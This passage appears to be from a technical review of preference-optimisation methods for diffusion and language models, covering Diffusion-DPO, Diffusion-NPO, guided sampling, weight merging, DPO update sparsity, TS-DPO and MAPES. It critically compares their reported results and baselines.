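With g = 1, the formula gives the prediction with the prompt. A larger g moves the result further from the prediction without the prompt. If the prediction for a pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, then g = 7.5, a common setting, gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes that such extrapolation makes pictures fit the prompt better but reduces their variety. The formula has the same form as a one-sided edit, with predictions in place of weights.

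### Diffusion-DPO

The DPO loss needs the probability of each response. A diffusion model cannot supply this for a finished picture, because it would have to add up every path from noise to that picture. Diffusion-DPO gets round the problem by splitting the loss into separate terms for each denoising step. The result is an upper bound on the original loss, as *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) explains. It then replaces each step's log-probability with a squared prediction error. For one picture, let

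D(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t, t)‖²,

which is negative when the policy predicts the noise better than the reference model does. In the form given by *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the loss for a pair is

−log σ( −βTω · ( D(x_w) − D(x_l) ) ),

where T is the number of steps, ω is a weight for the noise level, and x_w and x_l are the preferred and dispreferred pictures. If βTω = 1,000 and D(x_w) − D(x_l) = −0.001, the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31, as in the sky example. The error differences are so small that Jiang and colleagues set β to 3,000 for SD1.5 and 5,000 for SDXL.

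Likelihood displacement can happen here too, because the loss falls even when predictions get worse for both pictures, as long as they worsen more for the dispreferred one. Jiang and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on points in eight clusters, four of which were marked as preferred. They report that DPO with a large β made both kinds of point less likely, and that long training led to collapse.

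Several rival methods generate pictures during training. DDPO uses reinforcement learning with a reward model and treats each denoising step as an action. D3PO has a loss close to Diffusion-DPO's but takes its noisy pictures from the model's own sampling, according to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024). SPO combines the DPO loss with new pictures that a reward model ranks, so it resembles online DPO.

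### Diffusion-NPO

Preference training usually changes a model's predictions with and without the prompt in the same direction, so guidance ends up pushing pictures away from a prediction that has also improved. In *Diffusion-NPO* (2025), Wang, Shui and colleagues instead use a second model for the prediction without the prompt. They train it with the usual methods on reversed preferences, much as Liang and colleagues did with language models.

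Using this reversed model directly often makes the two predictions too different. If they were independent noise with a variance of 1, the guided prediction would have a variance of g² + (g − 1)², or 98.5 for g = 7.5. Wang and colleagues therefore mix the weights:

θ_neg = θ0 + p(θ+ − θ0) + q(θ− − θ0),

where θ+ is the preference-trained model, θ− is the reversed one, and p and q are between 0 and 1. With p = 1 and q = 0, θ_neg is just θ+, which gives ordinary guidance.

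Most scores in these studies come from reward models for pictures. PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3 and ImageReward were all trained on human preferences. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, as were most of the DPO-based models, so PickScore may share their biases. A dash in the table means the study gives no result.

| Model | SD1.5: PickScore | SD1.5: HPSv2 | SD1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: HPSv2 | SDXL: ImageReward |
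|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.75 | 26.84 | 0.106 | 22.06 | 27.89 | 0.625 |
| DDPO | 21.06 | 24.91 | 0.082 | – | – | – |
| D3PO | 20.76 | 23.97 | −0.124 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 20.98 | 25.05 | 0.112 | 22.57 | 28.58 | 0.877 |
| SPO | 21.41 | 26.85 | 0.174 | 22.97 | 28.58 | 1.032 |
| Base model + NPO | 21.26 | 27.36 | 0.203 | 22.32 | 28.11 | 0.683 |
| DPO + NPO | 21.58 | 27.60 | 0.310 | 22.69 | 28.78 | 0.921 |
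| SPO + NPO | 21.65 | 27.09 | 0.194 | 23.08 | 28.70 | 1.047 |

NPO improved every model it was added to. On SD1.5, it raised DPO's PickScore from 20.98 to 21.58, above both DDPO and SPO. On SDXL, the gain was only 0.12, and SPO alone scored higher than DPO with NPO. The SDXL base model with NPO scored below ordinary DPO, so the reversed model was not a substitute for training towards preferred pictures.

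The SD1.5 table overstates some of NPO's gains over DPO. In two of the study's other tables, DPO's HPSv2 score is about 27.2 instead of 25.05, and its PickScore is 21.00 or 21.12. With those baselines, NPO raises HPSv2 by 0.3 to 0.4 points rather than 2.55, and PickScore by about 0.47 rather than 0.60. Wang and colleagues also copied the DDPO and D3PO results from the SPO paper, so differences in scoring may explain part of NPO's lead over reinforcement learning.

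A better control trains DPO for as many steps as DPO and NPO combined. On SD1.5, 2,000 steps of DPO plus 2,000 of NPO gave a PickScore of 21.47, compared with 21.06 for 4,000 steps of DPO. The combination also scored higher on HPSv2, ImageReward and an aesthetic score. DPO alone never exceeded a PickScore of 21.19, even with up to 20,000 steps, but its ImageReward score reached 0.398 after 14,000 steps, compared with 0.309 for the combination. Longer training therefore doesn't fully explain NPO's advantage, which depends partly on the score used.

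### How much comes from the reversed model

Training for longer is not the same as amplifying the change that DPO has already made. Suppose predictions changed in proportion to the weights, and in the same way with and without the prompt. Guidance with θ_neg would then have the same effect as ordinary guidance with a single model whose weights are

θ0 + (1 + (g − 1)(1 − p)) · (θ+ − θ0) − (g − 1)q · (θ− − θ0).

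Diffusion-NPO can therefore amplify the DPO change as well as subtract the reversed one. Wang and colleagues' first experiment used no reversed model. They set p = 0.6 and q = 0, which with g = 7.5 would multiply the DPO change by 1 + 6.5 × 0.4 = 3.6. These settings alone clearly improved on the DPO model's scores, much as ExPO did for language models.

They also tested p = 0 and q = 0, which uses the base model for the prediction without the prompt. On SD1.5 the PickScore was 21.26, between DPO's 21.12 and NPO's 21.58. On SDXL this setting made pictures blurry and lowered PickScore to 21.44, below the base model's 22.06. The same calculation puts the amplification at 7.5 times for SD1.5, which may be too much. The tables do not compare NPO with the milder mixture from the first experiment, so they don't show how much the reversed preferences add.

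*Self-NPO* (2025) suggests that moving away from a slightly worse model is useful even without preference labels. It produces this worse model by training on partly denoised pictures from the original model. On SD1.5, this raised PickScore from 20.75 to 21.00, about half of NPO's gain. On SDXL, it matched NPO's PickScore but achieved only about a fifth of NPO's gain on HPSv2.1. Some of the benefit thus comes from avoiding generally poor pictures, and preference labels add more on some scores than on others.

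Adding NPO to video models also showed signs of over-optimisation. Wang and colleagues added it to VADER, which trains a model directly on the gradients of a reward model. With PickScore as the reward, NPO raised the PickScore of animal videos from 22.97 to 24.16 but slightly lowered their aesthetic and ImageReward scores. In the study's human evaluation, 15 volunteers cast 750 votes comparing models with and without NPO. They favoured pictures made with NPO, most clearly for fine detail. The evaluation did not include a DPO baseline.

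### PGD and cPGD

Jiang and colleagues apply the guidance formula to preferences, alongside ordinary guidance for the prompt. Let f(θ) be the prediction of a model with weights θ. Their first method, preference-guided diffusion (PGD), amplifies the change made by a DPO model, θ+:

f_PGD = f(θ0) + λ( f(θ+) − f(θ0) ).

With λ = 1, PGD is the DPO model. A larger λ extrapolates as ExPO does, but it extrapolates predictions rather than weights. In the ideal case, PGD would be equivalent to DPO with β divided by λ. Jiang and colleagues varied β only in the toy experiment, so the image experiments again don't include DPO with a smaller β as a baseline.

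Their second method, contrastive PGD (cPGD), does not use the DPO loss. It fine-tunes one copy on the preferred pictures and another on the dispreferred ones, using the ordinary noise-prediction loss, so it is the image equivalent of two separate SFT runs. During sampling, it uses

f_cPGD = f(θ0) + λ( f(θ+) − f(θ−) ).

To see how cPGD relates to DPO, take λ = 1 and treat the combination as a single policy:

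log π = log π_ref + log π₊ − log π₋ − constant.

The log-ratio between this policy and the reference model is log π₊ − log π₋, apart from the constant. For a preference pair, the constant cancels and the difference between the two log-ratios is

m = log π₊(x_w) − log π₋(x_w) − log π₊(x_l) + log π₋(x_l).

The DPO loss is −log σ(βm), and its gradient is

−βσ(−βm) · ( ∇log π₊(x_w) − ∇log π₋(x_w) − ∇log π₊(x_l) + ∇log π₋(x_l) ).

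Dropping the factor βσ(−βm) and the two middle terms leaves

−∇log π₊(x_w) − ∇log π₋(x_l).

This is exactly the gradient for training one copy on preferred pictures and the other on dispreferred ones. Jiang and colleagues describe cPGD as DPO with a different weight on each pair. The weighting accounts for the missing factor, but the full gradient also contains the two middle terms, which push each copy away from the other copy's pictures. In cPGD, the only such push comes from the subtraction during sampling.

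Each copy only learns to make its own pictures more likely, so training cannot reduce the loss by making both pictures in a pair less likely. However, cPGD treats all pairs equally, whereas DPO focuses on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong.

Neither method samples exactly from the combined distribution, as Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models*. Exact sampling would require combining the clean distributions and then adding noise, but guidance combines distributions that already contain noise. For example, multiplying a bell curve of variance 1 by itself gives a variance of 0.5, and adding noise of variance 1 then gives 1.5. Adding the noise first gives a variance of 2, and multiplying that curve by itself gives 1. Language models have an exact probability for each next token, so the corresponding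 method for text avoids this error.

### Guided sampling against DPO

The table shows win rates against the base model on three sets of prompts. Each win rate is an average over PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv3, ImageReward, an aesthetic score that ignores the prompt, and CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Base model | Prompts | DPO | PGD | cPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Pick-a-Pic | 66.3% | 69.4% | 70.5% |
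| SDXL | HPDv2 | 65.8% | 71.1% | 67.3% |
| SDXL | Parti-Prompts | 64.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| SD1.5 | Pick-a-Pic | 65.3% | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| SD1.5 | HPDv2 | 67.2% | 65.9% | 77.7% |
| SD1.5 | Parti-Prompts | 62.2% | 60.4% | 68.3% |

cPGD beat DPO in all six comparisons. PGD did so on SDXL but lost two of the three comparisons on SD1.5. Jiang and colleagues suggest that cPGD did better on SD1.5 because the pictures in the preference data are generally better than what that model produces.

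The DPO baseline is a public checkpoint that other researchers trained. Jiang and colleagues trained the DPO model inside PGD themselves, with an effective learning rate about 20 times lower. They do not report scores for that model on its own, so PGD's lead could come from the guidance, the lower learning rate or both.

A second experiment used HPDv3, another preference dataset, for which the researchers could not simply have reused the Pick-a-Pic checkpoint. On a high-quality subset, SDXL had an HPSv3 score of 7.08, DPO 8.03, PGD 9.46 and cPGD 10.05. On the full dataset, DPO scored 8.26, PGD 10.07 and cPGD 9.24. Guidance therefore still scored higher than DPO when all methods used the same data, but the study does not describe a search over DPO's settings.

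In the human study, 20 people each judged pictures for 55 prompts, for a total of 1,100 decisions. For each prompt, they saw six pictures in random order, without the methods' names, and chose one to three of them.

| Method | Selections | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 208 | 18.9% |
| MaPO | 197 | 17.9% |
| NPO | 256 | 23.3% |
| DPO | 324 | 29.5% |
| cPGD | 363 | 33.0% |
| PGD | 500 | 45.5% |

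PGD's lead over DPO is far too large to be chance, but a lead the size of cPGD's, 39 selections, would arise by chance about one time in seven even if every selection were independent. PGD and cPGD also differed much more in the participants' selections than in the automatic scores. Jiang and colleagues suspect that people tended to choose the most distinctive pictures, which would exaggerate PGD's lead and understate cPGD's. All the cPGD and PGD pictures came from guided sampling, so the study provides no human evidence about merged weights.

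### Whether plain fine-tuning is enough

An ablation in the same study raises doubts about plain SFT. Jiang and colleagues trained the cPGD copies with and without example weights taken from the DPO loss, using the same λ. Plain SFT stayed near a 50% win rate, while the weighted version reached 58.2% on PickScore, 59.7% on ImageReward, 62.8% on CLIP score and 76.2% on HPSv2.

These results are hard to reconcile with the main experiments, where cPGD won 80.0% of PickScore comparisons but is described as using only the plain loss. The main experiments may have used the weights too, or the ablation may have used a different λ or opponent. If the weights are essential, cPGD still relies on DPO to determine which examples matter.

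Lu and colleagues provide some evidence that plain SFT can work. They tested guidance with separate SFT copies of SDXL on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Method | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 22.11 | 0.29 | 36.99 |
| DPO | 22.41 | 0.30 | 37.78 |
| SFT on preferred pictures | 22.34 | 0.31 | 37.20 |
| Guidance: preferred copy minus SDXL | 22.33 | 0.31 | 37.52 |
| Guidance: preferred copy minus dispreferred copy | 22.43 | 0.30 | 37.83 |

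The two-sided version performed about as well as DPO. It scored 0.10 higher than the one-sided version on PickScore and 0.31 higher on CLIP score, but slightly lower on HPSv2. Lu and colleagues chose the guidance strength on separate validation prompts, so their comparison is less likely than Liang's to reflect only a longer step. The results suggest that the dispreferred copy helps a little, although small differences on 500 prompts are weak evidence.

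### Merging the copies into one model

Guided sampling is slow because every step needs predictions from several models. PGD doubles the sampling time and cPGD triples it. Applying cPGD to only the first 10 of 50 steps takes 1.4 times as long as ordinary sampling, but reduces the PickScore win rate from 79.1% to 70.2%. To avoid this slowdown, Jiang and colleagues trained a single model to reproduce the guided predictions. After 500 training steps, it still beat DPO on PickScore and HPSv3.

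Merging the weights needs no further training. For a small weight change Δ,

f(θ0 + Δ) ≈ f(θ0) + JΔ,

where J is the matrix of first derivatives of the predictions with respect to the weights. Applying this to both copies in cPGD gives

f(θ0) + λ( f(θ+) − f(θ−) ) ≈ f(θ0) + λJ(θ+ − θ−) ≈ f( θ0 + λ(θ+ − θ−) ).

Sampling from a single model with weights θ0 + α(θ+ − θ−) should therefore behave roughly like guided sampling with three models. By the same argument, PGD should roughly correspond to the one-sided edit θ0 + α(θ+ − θ0).

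The approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. For the one-sided edit, let Δ = θ+ − θ0, let a = JΔ, and let b be the second derivative of the predictions along Δ, which measures curvature. To second order, the two methods give

guided: f(θ0) + λa + ½λb,

merged: f(θ0) + αa + ½α²b.

Setting α = λ removes the difference in a but leaves an error of

½λ(1 − λ)b.

At λ = 10 this is ½ × 10 × (−9)b = −45b, while guidance itself changes the prediction by 10a + 5b. If b pointed in the same direction as a, the error would be about 4% of the guided change if b were 1% as large as a, and about 43% if it were 10% as large. Choosing α = 6 instead changes the difference to 4a − 13b, which reduces the error from curvature but weakens the overall effect.

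For the two-sided edit, the merged model's curvature term depends on θ+ − θ−. If both copies had moved in nearly the same direction, this difference would be short, and even α = 10 might be a modest step. If they had moved in exactly opposite directions, the difference would be twice as long as either change, and the curvature term at α = 10 would be 200b, where b now refers to one copy's change. In guided sampling, the two copies' curvature terms would cancel if the changes were opposite. Jiang and colleagues do not report the lengths or angles of these changes, so it is unclear which case is closer to what happened.

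They tried several values of α and chose 6 for the one-sided merge and 10 for the two-sided merge. The table shows win rates against SDXL on the 424 Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Score | DPO | Two-sided merge | One-sided merge of the DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 71.7% | 76.2% | 87.0% |
| HPSv2 | 77.6% | 84.2% | 88.9% |
| HPSv3 | 67.9% | 72.4% | 84.4% |
| Aesthetic | 53.3% | 45.0% | 59.9% |
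| CLIP score | 61.6% | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| ImageReward | 65.8% | 71.7% | 77.6% |
| Average | 66.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% |

The two-sided merge beat DPO on five of the six scores, but its average lead was only 3.4 points. With 424 prompts, a win rate near 70% on a single score has a standard error of about 2 points, so a lead that small could be due to chance. The one-sided merge's lead of 10.6 points is much harder to explain by chance.

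The one-sided merge also outperformed the guided sampling it was meant to approximate, 76.9% against 69.4%. A faithful approximation would only have matched it, so the choice of α or the curvature may have helped. Jiang and colleagues do not say whether they chose α on separate prompts. If they used the test prompts, the merged models' win rates are somewhat too high, and the borrowed DPO checkpoint was not similarly adjusted.

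The two merges differ in how their copies were trained as well as in the number of copies. The one-sided merge takes θ+ from DPO training on pairs, which already uses the dispreferred pictures, while the two-sided merge combines two copies trained with the noise-prediction loss. The 7-point gap between them therefore does not show that subtracting a dispreferred copy does harm. Testing a one-sided merge of the copy trained on preferred pictures and a two-sided merge of a DPO model and a reversed one would separate the effects. The table also has no results for either θ+ model without extrapolation, although testing them required no more training.

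Lu and colleagues show how much the comparison between merging and guidance can depend on the scaling coefficient. They merged five one-sided weight changes, each for a different goal, into SDXL and compared the result with guidance on the same 200 prompts. At a coefficient of 1, merging had a PickScore of 22.13 and guidance had 22.59. At 0.3, merging reached 22.57. Guidance was safer at every coefficient, according to an explicit-image detector, but images from the merges with smaller coefficients looked more like photographs.

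Some baselines were stronger than the public DPO checkpoint. On the same 424 prompts, the DPO model with NPO averaged 70.4% with guided sampling, slightly above the two-sided merge. SPO averaged 77.0%, level with the one-sided merge, although it won only 33.3% of comparisons on CLIP score. Jiang and colleagues left SPO out of their direct comparison because it trains on new pictures using reward models, whereas the other methods use fixed pairs. This is fair when comparing offline methods, but it means neither merge has shown a clear advantage over online preference training.

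## Whether separately trained weight changes can be added together

Preference Vector adds one weight difference for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. When Liang and colleagues added two more preferences, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores both fell. Adding weight changes works as intended only if each change doesn't affect the behaviour trained by the others. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why DPO changes might meet this condition better than SFT changes do. Their theory covers small changes, and they measured interference only on GPT-2. In experiments on larger models, merging separately trained DPO models has often worked better than one DPO run on all the data, but the result depends heavily on the merging rule.

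### The linear approximation

For a preference pair i, the DPO margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards. It is 0 at the starting weights, and for a small weight change Δθ it is roughly

margin_i ≈ Φ_i · Δθ, where Φ_i = β( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ).

The gradients are computed at the starting model's weights. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) approximation keeps Φ_i fixed throughout training, as if the model's log-probabilities were linear in its weights.

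Under this approximation, the effects of two weight changes add, so interference between them is predictable but can still occur. Suppose a model has two weights, helpfulness training changes them by (0.5, 0), and harmlessness training changes them by (0, 0.5). A harmlessness pair with Φ = (−0.4, 3) gains 1.5 from the harmlessness change and loses 0.2 to interference from the helpfulness change, for a total of 1.3. If Φ were (0, 3), there would be no interference, because Φ would be at right angles to the helpfulness change.

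### DPO as maximum-margin classification

With Φ_i fixed, the DPO loss for a pair is log(1 + e^(−Φ_i · Δθ)), the loss used in logistic regression. After training for a time T, the weight change is a weighted sum of the pairs' gradient vectors:

Δθ(T) = Σ_i A_i(T) · Φ_i,

where A_i(T) adds up, over training, the weight σ(−margin_i) that the DPO gradient gives to pair i. Easy pairs soon stop contributing. If some weight change ranks every pair correctly, the direction of Δθ approaches the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. This is a known result for logistic regression.

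If three pairs have Φ = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3), the best direction of length 1 is (0.71, 0.71), which gives margins of 0.71, 0.71 and 4.24. Removing the third pair would not change this direction, because the first two determine it. Sasaki and Sato call those two support pairs.

They prove an upper limit on the number of support pairs. For a sample of 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, the limit was 14 for GPT-2 Small and 11 for GPT-2 Medium. Real training also concentrated on a minority of pairs, but less sharply. With 1,000 pairs, the top tenth of pairs accounted for 40% to 44% of the total A_i after 1,000 passes on the GPT-2 models. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the top tenth accounted for 52% and 44% after three passes.

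The second part of the theory concerns which weights each pair affects. Each token's contribution to a response's log-probability depends on the text before it. Suppose the two answers are "The sky is blue because air scatters light" and "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea". The first five words have the same context in both, so their gradients are identical and the subtraction in Φ removes them. After the answers diverge, a word they share has a different context in each, so its gradients cancel only partly. The original sky answers have no common opening, so nothing in them cancels exactly.

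Sasaki and Sato examined gradient vectors for five models with 124 million to 9 billion weights. For DPO, 91% to 95% of the entries were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% for SFT, which has no subtraction.

They conclude from these two results that a DPO update is a sparse combination of sparse vectors, and therefore sparse. But this follows only if the support pairs affect many of the same weights. If each of 14 pairs affected a different 9% of GPT-2 Small's weights, together they would cover the whole model.

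### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, described the property that would make adding task vectors work perfectly, called weight disentanglement. For two task vectors τ1 and τ2, it requires

f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + α2τ2) = g1(x; α1τ1) + g2(x; α2τ2) + g0(x),

where f is the model's output, g1 is zero for any input outside the first task, g2 is zero for any input outside the second, and g0 is zero for inputs from either task. On the first task's inputs, the merged model then behaves as if it contained only τ1. Ortiz-Jimenez studied models that combine images and text, and found that the property arises in pre-training and that fine-tuning a linearised model strengthens it. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) objects that the definition describes an ideal outcome without explaining its cause, and links that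 outcome to weight vectors at right angles to each other.

The definition assumes that the tasks have separate inputs. Sasaki and Sato meet this by treating a whole preference pair, including its order, as the input. This is awkward for PKU-SafeRLHF, where each pair of responses has both a helpfulness and a harmlessness label. When the labels agree, the same ordered pair belongs to both tasks. When they disagree, one task's Φ is the negative of the other's, so each change undoes part of the other.

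### Interference on GPT-2

Sasaki and Sato measured interference as the inner product between one task's update, scaled to length 1, and the other task's average gradient. They also took the 1% of weights with the largest average gradients for each task and calculated the overlap, the share of the combined set that appears in both. The first task was always helpfulness in HH-RLHF, and each measurement used 100 pairs.

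| Second task | Model | Interference, SFT | Interference, DPO | Overlap, SFT | Overlap, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-2 Small | 9.12 | 0.258 | 54.9% | 18.9% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-2 Medium | 3.22 | 0.191 | 49.3% | 11.4% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-2 Small | 21.2 | 1.91 | 68.4% | 25.2% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-2 Medium | 19.8 | 0.852 | 60.5% | 17.7% |

Interference was 11 to 35 times lower under DPO, but part of that gap may come from a difference in scale. Sasaki and Sato define the DPO gradient vectors with the factor β and the SFT ones without it. With β = 0.1, this alone would lower the measured interference tenfold. It could also inflate the share of near-zero entries if the cut-off was the same for both methods. The overlap does not depend on scale and was still 2.7 to 4.3 times lower under DPO, a clear advantage, although two random sets of 1% would overlap by only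 about 0.5%.

A merging test gave similar results. When Sasaki and Sato added the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors for GPT-2 Medium, the helpfulness score fell from 0.668 to 0.641 with DPO and from 0.631 to 0.521 with SFT. Across the four comparisons, scores fell about two to four times as much with SFT as with DPO. The researchers selected α for each target task, so the two scores for a pair of tasks may come from different merged models.

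### What the theory leaves open for large edits

The theory combines two results whose conditions conflict. The linear approximation holds only near the starting weights, but the maximum-margin result holds in the limit of endless training, when the weight change grows without bound. In the 1,000-pass run on GPT-2 Medium, the average log-probability of preferred responses fell from −247 to −308 and that of dispreferred responses from −259 to −437. Changes that large make it doubtful that the gradients stayed fixed, as the linear approximation requires. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the approximation may fail during DPO training of large models. They also assume, rather than derive, that the gradient vectors are sparse, and expect this sparsity to weaken when the two responses share little text.

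Preference Vector's results can be used to test the linear approximation on larger models. Swapping the labels only changes the sign of each Φ_i, so if the model were linear, reversed DPO would produce the opposite weight change, and the cosine between the two changes would be −1. Liang and colleagues' cosines for helpfulness were only −0.50 to −0.71, and their DPO runs with different seeds gave weight changes too similar for noise to explain the difference. The linear approximation was therefore inaccurate even for ordinary DPO runs on models with 3 to 8 billion weights.

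Adding weight changes introduces a further error, related to the curvature error in merged image models. Adding τ1 and τ2 contributes an extra term, τ1ᵀHτ2, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of a pair's margin. Doubling both changes doubles their intended effects but quadruples this term. The term can be large even when interference is low in the linear approximation, so the theory provides little reassurance about edits with large scaling coefficients.

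### Few changed weights or many small changes

Sasaki and Sato set out to explain a finding in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Mukherjee's team compared public models before and after training and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. DPO left 81% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 model and 95% in the 70-billion-weight one. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the models the team examined.

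The choice of loss doesn't seem to be the main cause of sparse updates. DPO left only about 7% of the weights unchanged when developers hadn't first done SFT on similar text, while SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse mainly when the training responses resemble what the policy would already write. The cancellation Sasaki and Sato describe depends on the text that two responses share, and doesn't explain why earlier SFT matters so much.

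Number formats are another possible cause. Most models store weights in bfloat16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so rounding erases an update that moves a weight from 1 to 1.003. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes much of the sparsity to this rounding together with low learning rates, and finds that most updates are too small to change the stored weights at a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. DPO commonly uses even lower rates. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a measure that accounts for the format and still found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Even so, "unchanged" can mean that a weight changed by too little to register.

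Small weight changes can substantially alter a model's behaviour. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) generated 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations and used DPO to train GPT-2 Medium on them. The model's toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke it fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. After training, the weights in every part of the model still had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values.

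The model's middle layers add up many stored vectors, each multiplied by an activation that depends on the text. Some of these vectors make swear words more likely. DPO left those vectors in place but lowered their activations, because small changes across the earlier layers had shifted the signals that trigger them. Lee and colleagues brought the toxicity back by making the vectors easier to activate. They also subtracted a toxic direction from the model's last layer as it generated text, which required no training. At about the same perplexity as DPO, this lowered toxicity to 0.245, slightly worse than DPO's result.

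Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that the toxic vectors explain only part of DPO's effect. They took four models without DPO and set the activations of the toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in these layers, about half of which lowered toxicity while the other half raised it. If the result depends on a balance among so many small shifts, adding a second weight change could upset that balance without altering any single weight by much.

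Sparse changes can also overlap. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sets of weights changed by different runs overlapped 1.6 to 2.6 times as much as random sets would, even when the data or the algorithm differed. The weight changes were also almost full rank, at 99.8% of the maximum for Tülu 3 8B. Damirchi's method of subtracting only the unique part of a task vector needs directions that the vector cannot affect, and there would be few of these here unless researchers first discarded the vector's weaker directions.

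Sparse, orthogonal updates do not guarantee a good merge either. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) merged two 7-billion-weight models trained with RLVR, whose updates were sparse and almost orthogonal in every layer. Every merging method they tried lowered accuracy on school mathematics below the two models' average, whereas merging two SFT models raised it. Simple averaging may explain part of the loss, because it halves each change, and orthogonal changes do not reinforce each other as similar ones do, so they lose more of their strength. The models were not trained with DPO, but the experiment weakens the general argument that low overlap is enough for a good merge.

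### TS-DPO

If curvature causes the trouble, one remedy is to train a model that has none. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, proposes Tangent-Space DPO (TS-DPO), which replaces the model during training with

f(x; θ0) + J(x) · Δθ,

where J is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs at θ0. The starting weights stay frozen, and DPO trains only Δθ. Users can then combine the changes for several preferences, each with its own strength. Computing J(x) · Δθ at every pass raised training time from about 2.5 to 3.5 hours per preference. Copying Δθ into the ordinary weights would avoid that computation when the model writes, but would also bring back the curvature.

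Erdogan trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 6,000 helpfulness pairs and, separately, on 6,000 verbosity pairs. One baseline added the task vectors from two ordinary DPO runs, and the other ran DPO once on the combined data. There was no RLHF baseline. The table shows how often each model assigned the higher likelihood to the preferred response in a held-out pair. The helpfulness change is always applied at strength 1.

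| Method | Strength of verbosity change | Helpfulness pairs | Verbosity pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO vectors | 0 | 79.9% | 27.9% |
| Ordinary DPO vectors | 1 | 42.3% | 46.1% |
| Ordinary DPO vectors | 5 | 44.9% | 43.7% |
| TS-DPO | 0 | 78.5% | 30.5% |
| TS-DPO | 1 | 79.2% | 36.5% |
| TS-DPO | 5 | 73.9% | 41.9% |

When the verbosity vector was added at full strength, the ordinary DPO model lost its ability to rank helpfulness pairs, while the TS-DPO model kept it. The methods were much closer when the two strengths added up to 1. At 0.5 each, helpfulness accuracy was 77.2% for ordinary DPO and 76.6% for TS-DPO. Linear training therefore helped mostly with longer steps, where curvature should matter most.

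Differences in training may account for some of the gap. Erdogan chose learning rates on validation data, and ordinary DPO's rate for helpfulness was 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times TS-DPO's and 50 times the original DPO default. A lower rate might have produced DPO vectors that combine better. The verbosity training also worked poorly for both methods. Models with only the verbosity change ranked about 39% of verbosity pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

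Erdogan also scored written answers with a reward model and reports that TS-DPO generally gave higher helpfulness at similar verbosity, including against DPO on the combined data. Those scores are hard to trust because the ordinary DPO model with only the helpfulness change appears three times in the results, with helpfulness scores of 31.5, 50.5 and 51.3.

### MAPES

In *MAPES*, Kim and Lee (2026) accept that a merge will do some damage and train the model again afterwards. They used UltraFeedback, which rates each response for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, and assigned each pair of responses to the value on which the two differed most. They trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra matrices added to frozen weights) for each value, using a form of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with large differences.

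Their merging rule keeps the largest 20% of each adapter's changes. For each weight, it selects a sign and averages the changes with that sign, giving up to twice as much influence to those that match the DPO gradient for their own value. A final stage continues DPO on the merged model, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the adapters' combined predictions.

All the baselines used preference pairs, and none used PPO. Besides plain DPO, they included three variants designed for several values: CDPO, MODPO and RA-DPO. Kim and Lee also averaged their own adapters equally, as in a rewarded soup, with no further training. The table shows averages over five benchmarks and three seeds.

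| Starting model | No training | DPO | Best DPO variant | Plain average of adapters | MAPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5 | 38.1 | 39.8 | 39.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.2 | 42.3 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.5 | 39.3 | 42.0 | 40.2 | 43.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2 | 42.9 | 44.3 | 44.5 | 46.2 |

MAPES gained 3.3 to 6.7 points over DPO and took 15% to 19% more GPU time. The comparison with the baselines was reasonably fair, since each method's learning rate was selected from the same three values using held-out pairs. Not every skill improved; on Llama-3.2-3B, for example, accuracy in following precise instructions fell from 36.6% to 34.4%. The training data also share prompts with the truthfulness benchmark, which could inflate truthfulness scores for all the trained models.

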